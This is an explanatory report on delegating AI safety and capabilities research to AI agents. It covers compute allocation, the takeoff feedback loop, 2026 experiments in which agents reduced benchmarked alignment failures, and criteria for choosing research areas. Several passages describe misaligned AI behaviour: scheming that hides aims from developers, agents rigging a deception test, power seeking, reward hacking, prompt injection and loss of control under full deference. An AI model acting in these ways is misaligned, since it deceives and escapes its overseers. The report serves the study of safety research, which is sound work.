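# Handing Off AI Research to AI Agents: Which Research to Assign and How Much Compute to Give It

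## What does it mean to hand off AI research to AI agents?

Handing off AI research means giving AI agents the work that researchers at AI companies have done until now: coming up with ideas, writing code to test them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent given a request such as "find out why this training run keeps crashing" can open the log files, try a fix, read the error message and try something else, for hours if necessary.

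The large developers have said openly that they want to hand off AI research to AI agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in 2025 that one was a few years away.

AI research has two broad purposes. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, for instance through better training methods, better data or more efficient code. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from AI systems. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for catching an agent that misbehaves, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems want and do what their developers intend. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more closely may make it both safer and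 easier to sell. Some developers are counting on agents to do the safety research that later, stronger systems will need. OpenAI pledged part of its computing power to this idea in 2023.

### The feedback loop

AI research is an unusual job to automate because it produces better AI. Suppose agents find a way to train models with less computing power. The company can then train a stronger model on the same chips, and agents built on that model find the next improvement sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that copies of an agent can work in parallel, day and night and much faster than people, as long as there is computing power to run them. If this feedback loop becomes strong enough, it leads to a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, mainly because AI systems do more of the research that improves AI.

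Nobody knows how strong the loop would be. Chan and colleagues call the evidence limited and identify two things that slow the loop. Experiments need computing power, which does not grow just because there are more agents, and companies take time to fit new tools into their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds human review, which limits the pace if people cannot read code as fast as Claude, the company's own model, writes it.

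The loop as described improves capabilities, but safety may not keep up. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the scenario that frightens him most, in which AI labour speeds up capabilities research enormously while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Those people run out of time unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold capabilities back. He concludes that developers should try very hard to automate safety research too.

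Handing off AI research to AI agents involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: which problems the agents work on, how much computing power ("compute") they get, and who has the authority to make those two choices. People currently have that authority. They could keep it while agents do all of the research, or gradually pass it to the agents. It could also end up with very few people. Chan and colleagues warn that a company with far fewer human researchers might leave decisions about dangerous systems to a handful of them, with few checks on what they do.

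### From help to full handoff

For example, a developer might want to test a new model for deception by checking whether it claims to have finished a coding task when it has failed.

In the most familiar arrangement, a researcher builds the test with help from an AI assistant. She writes fifty tasks that the model being tested cannot complete, then has the assistant write five hundred more on the same pattern and the code to run them. She reads the tested model's reports and decides which are deceptive and which are honest mistakes. The assistant saves her a few weeks, but she still makes every judgement.

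When she delegates the work, she instead writes a one-page brief asking for a test that catches at least nine in ten false claims of success, with few false alarms, and setting a limit on compute. Agents invent the tasks, run them on several models, discard the uninformative ones, and send back a report. She checks a sample and returns the report with objections. The agents do nearly all of the research, but she chooses the problem, the standard and the budget, and the work does not count as finished until she accepts it.

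If the agents also propose what to test next, the researcher might argue with their list at first. After some months, she might approve new lists without reading them because the last ten were fine.

In a full handoff, people give up even the approval step. The agents conclude that deception is the weak point in the company's safety work, move compute from another project to study it, build the test, judge the results, and use them to decide whether the company trains its next model or waits. If the test is faulty, no person will catch the fault before the agents decide.

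Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, people do not use AI for the task, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it "assists", at 3 it "collaborates" by doing large chunks under close direction, at 4 it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. The researcher who wants help with her five hundred tasks is at about 2, and the one who writes a brief is at 4. Because each task is rated separately, one project can include several levels. The agents may lead in writing the code but add almost nothing to the question of what should count as deception. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic applied the scale to itself and put 26% of its AI research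 and development at "leads" in August 2026, with no measured area at 5.

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose this problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in compute.

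Sources differ on where delegation ends and handoff begins. Carlsmith places the line where people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that automated alignment research is safe and good. Using agents that match the best human experts need not cross that line, since people could let the research run and step in only when they spot a problem. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, sets a more demanding standard for what it calls full deference in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage risks that arise outside the company, and make the strategic decisions. The developer can also no longer contain them, so it would be in serious trouble if they turned out to be pursuing power for themselves. This report uses "full handoff"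 in this second sense. Redwood treats both trust in the AIs and loss of control over them as matters of degree, and expects developers to defer on particular tasks well before they defer on everything.

The researcher can also hand off trust and decisions separately. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust (the AI systems could ruin you if they chose to) from handing off decisions (they determine what happens, whatever the formal chain of command). If the agents could rig the deception test without anyone noticing, the researcher has handed them trust, even if she still picks every problem. She has handed them decisions if she approves their lists without reading them.

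A reader of the draft objected that "handing off trust" is a vague idea. A company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, but nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The reader thought it more natural to ask how much oversight there is and how good the checks are. The objection seems right about treating handoff as an event with a date, which the draft does for convenience while granting that handing off trust and handing off decisions are both matters of degree. It applies less to the point about decisions, because a company can gradually hand those off without anyone having proposed it.

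### What the compute is for

Safety research by AI agents uses compute in two ways. The agents need it to run, because each step an agent takes is a new run of a large model, and they need it for their experiments. In the deception example, these include running the finished test on a new model and training a small model to lie so that the agents can see whether the test catches it.

Faster or cheaper agents therefore do not speed up research in proportion. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out that multiplying the labour in capabilities research by five need not make the research go five times faster, because labour is only one input.

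Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips for research. Each agent runs on one chip and designs one experiment a day. A safety experiment uses four chips for a day, so a safety agent and its experiment need five. A capabilities experiment uses nineteen, so a capabilities agent and its experiment need twenty. The developer can buy more chips, but they take months to arrive, so for now giving more chips to one kind of research means taking them from the other.

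| Chips for safety | Safety experiments a day | Chips for capabilities | Capabilities experiments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 900 | 45 |
| 200 | 40 | 800 | 40 |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 25 |

Going from the first row to the second doubles the number of safety experiments and cuts capabilities experiments from forty-five to forty. The numbers are made up, but whenever safety starts with a small share, doubling it reduces the rest by only a small fraction. For comparison, Anthropic put safety's share at about 6% of its research and development compute in a sample week in July 2026, and at about 12% for the AI-driven part, according to Raj. The company cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute.

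How the developer divides its safety compute between agents and experiments also matters. If it uses fifty of its hundred safety chips to run agents, they design fifty experiments a day, but the other fifty chips can run only twelve of them. If it runs ten agents, their experiments fill forty chips and fifty stand idle. If agents needed only a quarter as much compute, each safety experiment would take 4.25 chips, including the agent's share, so a hundred chips could complete between 23 and 24 a day instead of 20, a gain of about 18%. Capabilities research would gain only 4%, because its experiments use nearly all of its compute. Research that needs no experiments, such as pure theory, could run four times as many agents on the same chips.

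### Why the order matters

That last calculation suggests that cheap agents could help safety more than capabilities, but they could also do the opposite. Much depends on which they help first. The forum forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* illustrates this with two imagined worlds.

In World 1, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, producing advances in a single year as large as those between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and has less clear signs of success, so AI does not speed it up much until 2032, when it is already far behind capabilities research. In World 2, agents become useful across many areas of research in 2030, and that year researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and in the study of how models work internally. Capabilities progress still depends mostly on huge increases in compute, so the extra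 labour does little for it. By the time AI begins to speed up capabilities research in 2032, researchers have already solved the key safety problems.

A tenfold speedup here means that a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten with today's tools. It does not require full automation. If the speedup lasts two years, then by 2032 World 1 has gained twenty years of capabilities progress and roughly two of safety progress, and World 2 has gained the reverse. According to the forecast, ten is an arbitrary number, cumulative progress is what matters, and any factor between two and thirty should lead to much the same conclusions.

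The author thinks the real world is heading closer to World 1, with most areas of capabilities research speeding up before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research gets clearer feedback. An agent that tries to make training code faster can time the code and know within minutes whether it succeeded. If an agent builds a deception test and finds no deception, the model may be honest or the test may be bad. Chan and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. The forecast is weak evidence, though, because its author spent only about a week on it and is unsure of the numbers behind it. The author also allows that one advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter less.

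Developers can also influence which research comes first. The author suggests that a company with a new model could apply it to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the invented developer gave all 1,000 chips to safety for that month, and the agents had enough experiments worth running, it would run as many safety experiments as it usually does in ten months with 100 chips. It would also run no capabilities experiments that month, which would be hard for a company to accept if its nearest rival were a few weeks behind.

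## How well can AI agents do safety research today?

A month of extra chips helps only if agents can use them to do sound safety research. Experiments published in 2026 suggest they can for some problems. Agents reduced ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small models, and their methods outscored the ideas of experienced researchers. But when another team gave the same AI model two open research questions, it spent six days on each and wrote papers that experts firmly rejected.

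### Fixing failures that have a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time. Each failure already had several published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring answers.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
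|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it knows to be false |
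| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that other agents had compiled. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code to check that the method did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard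 that all five agents could read before their next attempt.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. If a model starts at 60% on a benchmark and training raises it to 90%, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when improvement is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting point, the method scores zero. A method also failed outright if it clearly lowered the model's results in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

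Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The agents might have found tricks that work only on those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues also tested the leading method for each failure on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. All ten methods beat the untrained model on these benchmarks. Most of the gains also appeared in Petri, an automated tool that holds adversarial conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their results did not generalise, so some of the credit belongs to the people who had built several good benchmarks for the same failure.

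### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, not counting the chips for training. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

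However, the researchers had only one attempt. They submitted an idea, the study team implemented it, and they could not see its score and revise it. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. Anthropic and the paper therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

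Picking the best of 150 attempts also exaggerates the agents' lead, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the highest scores are partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the top method would score about eight points too high.

The scoring rule also made it hard for first attempts to score well, because an idea got a zero if even one benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities, though a researcher with a second attempt might have fixed a failed idea.

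On deception, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which human result one uses. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% is an average of the agents' final results over several runs, each reached after many attempts. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean the best person closed roughly two thirds of the gap in a single try without feedback.

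The agents mostly refined methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. Chen and colleagues tested whether more human direction would help by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents can choose their own approach once someone has defined the problem and how to score it. They may still need human ideas, though, because both groups had read the same literature. In a single run on sycophancy without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

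### From small models to a commercial one

The models in the main experiment had between two and seven billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Developers hope a model can help align a stronger successor, and Chen and colleagues made one early attempt at something closer to this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

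In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is encouraging, but the test favoured Sonnet 5. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on the same audit score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's production training has to deal with many other problems, so the company's statement that the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers rely heavily on that kind of training, so a fix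 that doesn't survive it would be of limited use.

The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better. Some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and the agents would have had no score to improve on those.

Anthropic's earlier experiments in 2026 also used problems with a score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak on targeted tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) reports the project on weak supervisors, a problem that matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does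 as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to a secondary summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The human researchers were able to iterate in this project, so its result is stronger evidence than the contest with the 28 researchers.

### Two questions without a score

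Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no benchmark to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for chips, and full internet access. The people who had set the questions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

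One question is close to safety research. It is about how the "personas" that language models take on are structured and how well developers can control them. The other is how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it received before.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their coauthors before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

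The papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the ones the reviewers had started with. The agents had trouble after a setback with those hypotheses.

In the personas run, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other run, the agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it stopped looking for new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy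 that is highly non-scientific."

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and to several outside reviewing tools. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

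Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, to see whether a different model would do better. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a realistic dataset, but it spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas and had little left when it began to test one at scale. The money ran out in just over two days, and this agent didn't make a novel contribution either.

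Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim. The original authors had spent months on their questions, but more time might not have helped the agents, since they did not use the resources they had.

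Models stronger than Opus 4.8 already existed when the study came out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. The current results are evidence about one generation of agents and could soon be outdated.

### What the score changes

Opus 4.8 powered the agents in both main experiments, so a difference in models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score. If a change to a training method raised the score from 40% to 45%, the agent could tell within the hour that the change was worth keeping. An agent that gets "weak reject" ten times in a row can tell that its paper is bad, but not whether the last revision improved it.

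The study by Kirgis and colleagues fits this explanation. The agents handled engineering problems such as crashed machines well, and it is easy to check whether a machine has restarted. They failed at deciding whether a dataset was large enough, whether a negative result was convincing and whether an idea deserved another week, which no program could check for them.

The two experiments also differ in trial length, prior work and the standard for success. Chen and colleagues' agents ran half-hour trials, so most could fail without much loss, while an agent working on the personas question might need many hours for one good experiment. Those agents also had many published methods for their exact problem. A known technique, tuned over 150 attempts until it works, is useful to a developer with a sycophantic model, but a conference reviewer might reject it as unoriginal. A cleaner test would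 give the same agents one research question twice, once with a score and once without.

Still, the pattern matters for safety research because some of the field's central problems have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is hard to recognise. Failed research may also be hard to spot. The agents' papers on the two open questions were bad enough for experts to reject at once, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice.

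### What the developers measure inside their companies

Experiments show what agents can do in a set-up designed for them. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their daily research is done by agents. These figures cover AI research in general, and a company could automate much of it while still depending on people for its hardest safety problems.

Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude "leads" has risen quickly to 26%. It was under 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Claude either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to derive the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. This is a weakness, because a model reading those records may not be able to tell how much a person had to correct. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not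 how much the work is worth, so it would rise even if Claude only took over a large amount of routine debugging.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If open-ended research is more likely to have an uncertain outcome, as seems plausible, the figures leave out much of the work that is hardest for agents.

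OpenAI also reports that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counted by how long the agents run. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

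Anthropic has some evidence that its models are getting better at research judgement. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June post, the company's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, and Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged success in Anthropic's open-ended sessions. In their own experiments, the agents' AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright, so AI judges may be too generous on this kind of work. Choosing a good next step is also easier than recognising that a whole project should be abandoned, which the agents in those experiments failed to do.

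Even where agents clearly save researchers time, progress speeds up by less than those time savings suggest. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

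Both could be true. Suppose agents make half of a ten-week project four times as fast and leave the other half unchanged. The unchanged half still takes five weeks and the rest takes a little over one, so the whole project is only 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI likewise says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

The staff may also have overestimated the gain. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended larger staff surveys with different wording and more detailed answer options. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe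 from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of its own tests.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at productivity, benchmarks, revenue and the price of compute. He concluded that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

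## Which research areas are best suited to AI agents?

Good benchmarks made ten alignment failures suitable for agents, but even among problems without benchmarks, a thousand agents could help much more with some than with others. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a forum post from a Redwood Research writing programme that was online by March 2026, proposes five criteria for comparing problems.

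### Five criteria

Some research areas produce results that look like progress even when no one is making any. The post's example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model and how they produce its behaviour. Many new researchers had entered the field a couple of years earlier, often with a mistaken idea of how useful their work was. Their methods could explain perhaps 40 to 60% of some behaviour, which produced interesting results. The percentage came from reconstruction loss, which measures how much is lost when a researcher replaces the model's internal activity with the simplified version her explanation describes.

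According to the post, the things people care about may only show up at 99% or beyond. If a model lies once in 1,000 answers, an explanation could account for nearly everything the model does and still leave out whatever produces the lie.

The researchers honestly measured something real, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what they wanted to know. The field corrected itself partly because other researchers objected. Agents could repeat the mistake on a much larger scale. They will probably surpass people at engineering before they surpass them at deciding what to measure, so they could produce far more results without anyone getting better at recognising the useful ones. Research that looks like progress but isn't, even though nobody intended to deceive, is usually called slop. Developers can catch some of it by checking results, and they can also start with research areas that produce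 less of it.

A thousand agents are also of little use if they have to wait for one another. Agents can often work in parallel in AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to cause harm. For example, one agent can test whether a monitoring system detects stolen passwords while another tests whether it detects sabotaged code. The post's author thinks much experimental research on current models can be done in parallel too.

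Theoretical research more often gets stuck on one central problem. An example is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about in an AI system's representation of the world, which may be very different from a person's. If researchers need an answer before they can go further, and nobody understands the problem well enough to divide it up, extra agents can only attempt the same step in different ways. If a project has ten month-long steps that each depend on the one before, it takes ten months with ten agents or ten thousand. Agents that work five times as fast would finish it in two months, so theory can still gain from speed.

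Work that runs in parallel may still consist of long tasks. A hundred agents can independently build a hundred realistic test environments, but each one takes a long time. Task length matters because AI systems become able to do short tasks before long ones. Researchers often describe a system's limit as its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time.

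The post cites the AI Futures Model, which estimates that AI systems will need a time horizon of 130 years of work to replace the coding staff of a leading AI project. If the same horizon is enough to replace alignment researchers, which the post's author calls a naive assumption, the model estimates that this will happen around 2031. A research area whose problems split into tasks that take a couple of hours could speed up much earlier.

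Even then, a developer can't safely hand over every task shorter than the time horizon. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes would be serious and hard to notice. If a project has ten tasks and an agent gets each one right half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 98% per task, it will get all ten right 82% of the time. But if a quick test reveals each failure, the agent can try again, and 50% may be enough. Splitting a problem into short tasks therefore helps most when each task has its own check.

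A research area could do well on all of this and still contribute little to aligning systems much stronger than today's. The post's author thinks many lines of alignment research eventually arrive at similar problems and differ mainly in how quickly they get there. In the post's made-up example, two teams try to prevent scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later. One team tries to make a model behave well on every possible input, including inputs designed to break it. The other uses interpretability to find the parts of the model that contain its objectives and makes only those parts robust. If agents sped up both projects equally, the author would expect the second team to succeed much faster, because the first is solving a harder problem than it needs to.

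This criterion is the hardest to apply because nobody has aligned a system much more capable than people, so nobody can check which research achieves that fastest. The example also shows that the criteria can conflict, because the faster route depends on interpretability, where researchers have already mistaken partial results for success.

Finally, someone has to agree to run the research. When agents first become able to automate alignment research, AI companies will probably direct most of them, and may assign none to an area that looks pointless to their staff. The post's extreme case is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions in a world too complex for it to model exactly. If it turned out to be the best route to alignment, but only safety specialists could follow the evidence for it, companies would be very unlikely to commit all their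 alignment agents to it. It might then be better to look for something similar that companies would understand. The author suggests that it would probably be easier to persuade companies to support work by ARC, a group that also does alignment theory.

A company's leaders can misjudge the value of research. According to the post, what companies and new researchers can easily understand already strongly influences what human alignment researchers work on. If developers give leaders' opinions too much weight, they will assign agents the research that is easiest to explain to managers.

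The research that is easiest to hand off to agents may not be the most important. Sycophancy, one of the failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment, does well on four of the five criteria. It has good benchmarks, agents can work on it in parallel and in short trials, and companies have commercial reasons to want it fixed. It is less clear how much the work would help with a far stronger system. Ontology identification could matter a great deal for such a system, but it is hard to check, hard to divide and hard to explain to people outside the field.

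### Three ways of judging results

How easily research results mislead depends on how people judge them, so Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate the results.

The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number go up". Researchers have a precise measure, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet, and they succeed if it improves. Capabilities research has many such measures, and safety research has some, including how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a task, and how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor. The agents' clearest successes in 2026 were all on problems of this kind.

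Most science is harder to judge than that. A biologist reading a paper wants to know whether the experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits earlier findings and what it predicts. Those questions can't be answered with a single number, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he thinks fields are weaker where these are harder to use. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

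Carlsmith calls this second kind "normal science" and thinks it includes a lot of alignment research, such as training a model to pursue a hidden goal and then testing whether interpretability tools can find the goal. He expects this research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate those fields, for example to cure diseases, and the methods they develop for judging an agent's biology research might work for alignment too. But Carlsmith worries that these methods could arrive too late, after agents have sped up capabilities research.

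The personas question from Kirgis and colleagues' study is normal science, and the agents' failure on it is only partly evidence against Carlsmith's optimism. Experts could evaluate the paper, as he expects. But the agents had no comparable judgement to guide them as they worked, and experts can't review every step of every project if thousands of agents are working at once.

The third kind is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, it includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and overall safety strategies. People have made progress on such questions, but they disagree about them far more persistently than scientists do about experimental results. Carlsmith is therefore wary of relying on human judgement here.

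Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* gives a related reason to expect agents to be weaker at this work. Good judgement in philosophy and strategy seems likely to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train, partly because correct answers are hard to generate, so people might have to write more of the training examples by hand. Carlsmith is less sure that conceptual research will be the hardest to automate. He already finds leading models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

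Research can also move from one kind to another. In 2018, researchers proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. At first, people could do little more than argue about whether this would work, but models are now good enough for experimenters to test ideas like it. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no experiment or proof can help by the time people need to judge it.

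A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that normal science depends on conceptual progress much more than Carlsmith recognises. The commenter's example is measuring how long the brain takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Even a simple measurement like this requires someone to ask whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to.

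The objection doesn't undermine Carlsmith's categories, because he defines them by how people check the research, not by the kind of thinking it takes. But it weakens the hope that agents will find normal science easy to learn. An agent could become very good at running experiments and still fail to ask whether they were the right ones, which is close to what happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Missing ideas are also hard to check for. A person can look into an agent's report that a paper ignores an important possibility, but a report that the paper has no gaps gives them nothing specific to look into.

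How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research alignment needs. Carlsmith says views range from it being basically the only kind that counts to it being basically irrelevant. He expects building a safe superintelligence to take a good deal of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build agents as good as the best human alignment researchers mainly by doing more of the experimental work they already do. Those agents could then run many experiments on how to judge conceptual research. The plan fails if building such agents requires a major conceptual advance that people can't make in time.

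### Scores for ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan applies similar ideas to particular research areas and puts numbers on them, comparing five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research.

The five safety areas are interpretability, AI control, alignment theory, scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluations. Alignment theory studies in the abstract what alignment requires and how it could fail. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon.

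Capabilities research includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, the later stage that makes it useful for particular kinds of work. It also includes data generation, which produces and selects training material; agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps; and efficiency research, which makes models cheaper to train and run.

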